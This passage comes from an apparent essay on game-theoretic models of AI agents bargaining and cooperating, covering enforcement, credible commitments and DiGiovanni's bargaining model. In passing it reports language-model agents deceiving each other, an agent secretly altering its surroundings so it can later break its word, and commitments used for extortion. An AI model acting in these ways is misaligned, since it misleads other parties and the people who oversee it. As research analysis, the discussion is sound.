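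The second step of the argument, that agents can't add enforcement, holds in the shared stock example because we gave the agents only two actions. Deployed agents may have access to a platform that suspends rule-breakers, a court that holds their owners liable, or a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses how commitment devices could help agents fund shared projects or avoid depleting a common resource. For instance, agents that develop AI could commit not to build systems above a certain level of capability without sufficient safeguards, as long as others did the same. The paper predicts a market for these devices because they make agreements possible. But many kinds of transaction can't yet take place on a blockchain, and it is unclear how reliably agents based on language models respond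 to threats or norms. Better cooperation between agents may also harm outsiders, including people who are less able to use the technology.

To include such enforcement in a Markov game, a modeller has to know what enforcement the agents have. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) studies when a prediction holds even if the modeller doesn't know this. In its model, players may let an intermediary choose their joint action, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least what she could guarantee herself against hostile play. In the shared-stock example, mutual taking meets this condition, but so do mutual restraint and many divisions in between. The modeller therefore can't safely predict mutual taking if the agents might have an intermediary the modeller doesn't know about.

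The paper also characterizes the games with only one possible outcome. Roughly, once the payoffs are suitably rescaled, any departure from that outcome must lower total welfare below what the players can guarantee by keeping to it. The shared stock is far from meeting this condition, because moving from mutual taking to mutual restraint raises total welfare from 10.5 to 60.

Capable agents may also find actions that the modeller left out, and these could make agreements easier to enforce or easier to break.

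### Which commitments others can believe

Agents do not need outside enforcement if they can verify one another's intentions. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* reviews several ways for advanced AI systems to do this and finds problems with each.

Today's AI systems come from large-scale training and are hard to interpret, unlike the elegantly structured systems that early writing on AI safety often imagined, which could check each other's source code. Two of today's systems might find each other even less credible than two humans would, because humans share an evolutionary history and have adapted to living in groups. Inspection could also fail if an agent had already secretly changed something in its surroundings to help it break its word later. Still, agents that others can trust have more opportunities to trade, so later systems may become more transparent.

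The parties could also jointly build an arbitrator, a system far more powerful than they are whose only task is to check whether they intend to keep their promises. It is unclear how powerful it would have to be, since researchers still understand little of how even a worm with 302 neurons works. The arbitrator would also be expensive, and nobody would pay more for it than an agreement is worth.

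Trust could also spread through a network. If A and C can't assess each other but both trust B, B can vouch for each to the other. The simplest devices are automatic and separate from the agent's reasoning, so others can understand them completely. The essay's example is a Soviet nuclear control system that sensor readings alone could supposedly trigger.

Parties can also give up options gradually, which Conitzer and Oesterheld compare to nuclear disarmament. The sides take turns removing one of their possible strategies, and each verifies the other's removal before making its own. The steps must be ordered so that neither side ever has a reason to stop. This process doesn't always lead to a good outcome, and determining whether it can is NP-hard in general. But cooperation is always attainable if the parties can also rule out randomized strategies. Committing step by step may be more natural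 for AI systems than for people, because programmers can commit lines of code in turn.

Agents may not reach a good result even when they can read each other's code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that games between such agents can have unstable or counterintuitive outcomes, and cites experiments in which language-model agents in these games both cooperated with and deceived each other.

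Credible commitments could make an AI system more trustworthy than a person. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of a system that commits to erasing any private information it receives. People can't do this because they can't forget at will. But the ability to make commitments also enables extortion, and it can leave agents unable to back out when the stakes are high.

Copies of the same program might cooperate without any commitment. If both companies license the same agent, each copy can reason that the other will probably do whatever it does, and that mutual restraint is better than mutual taking. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that this reasoning is controversial. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because one copy's restraint is evidence that the other restrains too, but not under causal decision theory, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.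 The test for a Nash equilibrium matches the causal view, since it changes one agent's policy while holding the others fixed.

### Bargaining without assuming equilibrium

DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, considers two agents that can make fully credible commitments and dispute a resource. Each agent will bargain through a program, which may respond to the other agent's program. The model divides the interaction at a time T, when both agents first know which program the other has committed to. Before T, each agent can

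- commit to restrictions on its program, or to one particular program;
- open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments;
- prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing new ways to commit.

After T, the programs output their demands and what each agent will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each agent does what its program specified, which may mean walking away or starting a conflict. A program might demand everything if it can prove that the other will concede, and otherwise accept no less than half.

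Instead of committing to everything at once, an agent can hand its remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory or has a surrogate goal, an added goal meant to draw threats away from what the agent originally cared about. The model leaves out private information, reputation and the choices of human developers, so it doesn't cover the game between companies described above. It also doesn't assume that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium or a cooperative bargaining solution.

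DiGiovanni distinguishes Prisoner's Dilemmas from bargaining problems in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents agree on which outcome to aim for, and each can commit to cooperating if the other does. In a bargaining problem, they prefer different efficient outcomes, and conditional commitments alone don't settle which one they get.

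Another essay, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains how agents with such powerful commitments could still fail to agree. We can apply its reasoning to the two timetables. Timetable A gives agent 1 a payoff of 5 and agent 2 a payoff of 2, timetable B gives each of them 3, and both get nothing if they clash. Agent 2 can avoid a clash by reading agent 1's program before choosing its own. But agent 1 can anticipate this and add a clause that commits it to A if agent 2 has looked, which leaves agent 2 with 2. If agent 2 instead commits to B without looking, it gets 3 if agent 1 goes along and 0 otherwise. Committing without looking is therefore better for agent 2 if it thinks the probability that agent 1 will go along is above 2/3.

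Agent 1 faces the same choice. It gets 3 if it looks and agent 2 insists on B, so committing blindly to A is better if it thinks the probability that agent 2 will go along with A is above 3/5. If both agents are this confident, both commit and get nothing. Choosing a program that lowers its demands after detecting a clash doesn't help either, because the other agent can write a program that demands more from such programs.

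Nash equilibrium rules out such a clash by assuming that each agent responds to what the other actually does. But here each agent has a reason not to find out what the other will do before committing. DiGiovanni considers three replies to this argument.

One reply is that rational agents learn to predict each other from past behaviour. DiGiovanni answers that earlier interactions may have had lower stakes or different rules, and that the other agent has probably changed its beliefs since then, so past behaviour doesn't determine what to expect in a new dispute. Another reply is that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. This works only for agents that reason in very similar ways, and rational agents may fall into several groups that reason differently. The third reply is that equilibrium models describe actual behaviour well. DiGiovanni points out that people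 often deviate from them even in simple games.

He proposes to treat each agent as deciding under uncertainty, and to ask which beliefs about the others are plausible. This approach assumes less than an equilibrium model but also predicts less. In the timetable example, it gives the two thresholds but not the probability that the agents will clash.

Agents may also lose less from failing to agree than the example suggests. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarizes a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, who constructed strategies for agents that are sufficiently transparent to each other. Each agent plausibly has its own incentive to adopt these strategies, and if all do, each gets at least as much as in the agreement it likes least. For the timetables, this would guarantee agent 1 a payoff of 3 and agent 2 a payoff of 2, even if their original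 demands clashed. DiGiovanni acknowledges that the argument depends on assumptions about the agents' beliefs, which critics have questioned.

A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that agents could limit the damage by making their punishments proportional. Suppose each side demands 51 per cent and destroys part of the other's share in proportion to the shortfall. Under the comment's rule, each ends up with 47 per cent.

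### Equilibrium as a test of stability

Equilibrium is still useful as a test of stability, in the sense that Holt and Roth (2004) discuss in *The Nash equilibrium*, rather than as a prediction. In the table for the two companies, an agent that always restrains and an agent with the trigger policy earn 30 each. This pair fails the test because the company with the trigger policy could gain 4.5 by switching to an agent that always takes.

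The test is most informative when companies can revise their agents, because an arrangement that fails it may last only until the next update. It is less informative about a single dispute between agents with irrevocable commitments. For example, two agents that have committed to different timetables cannot switch, even though each would gain by doing so.

An arrangement that passes may still be fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network and others then punish the defector. As the parameters changed gradually, the largest group that could sustain cooperation suddenly shrank from all the players to none.

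The choice of model therefore depends on what the agents and their developers can change, verify and enforce:

| Conditions | Who makes the strategic choices | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| agents are still training together | developers, through the learning algorithms | Markov game with a model of how the agents learn |
| agents in use can change their policies, and nothing enforces promises | the agents | Markov game with history-dependent policies |
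| policies are frozen, but others can't inspect them | the developers | a game in which developers choose agents without seeing each other's choice |
| policies are frozen, open to inspection and hard to replace | the developers | a game in which one developer commits first, or both submit programs |
| a court, platform or smart contract enforces some terms | whoever can accept the terms | Markov game that includes those terms |
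| the parties can enforce any agreement, and talks are likely to succeed | the parties to the agreement | a cooperative solution |
| agents can commit irrevocably and disagree about how to divide a gain | the agents | DiGiovanni's model, with explicit beliefs |
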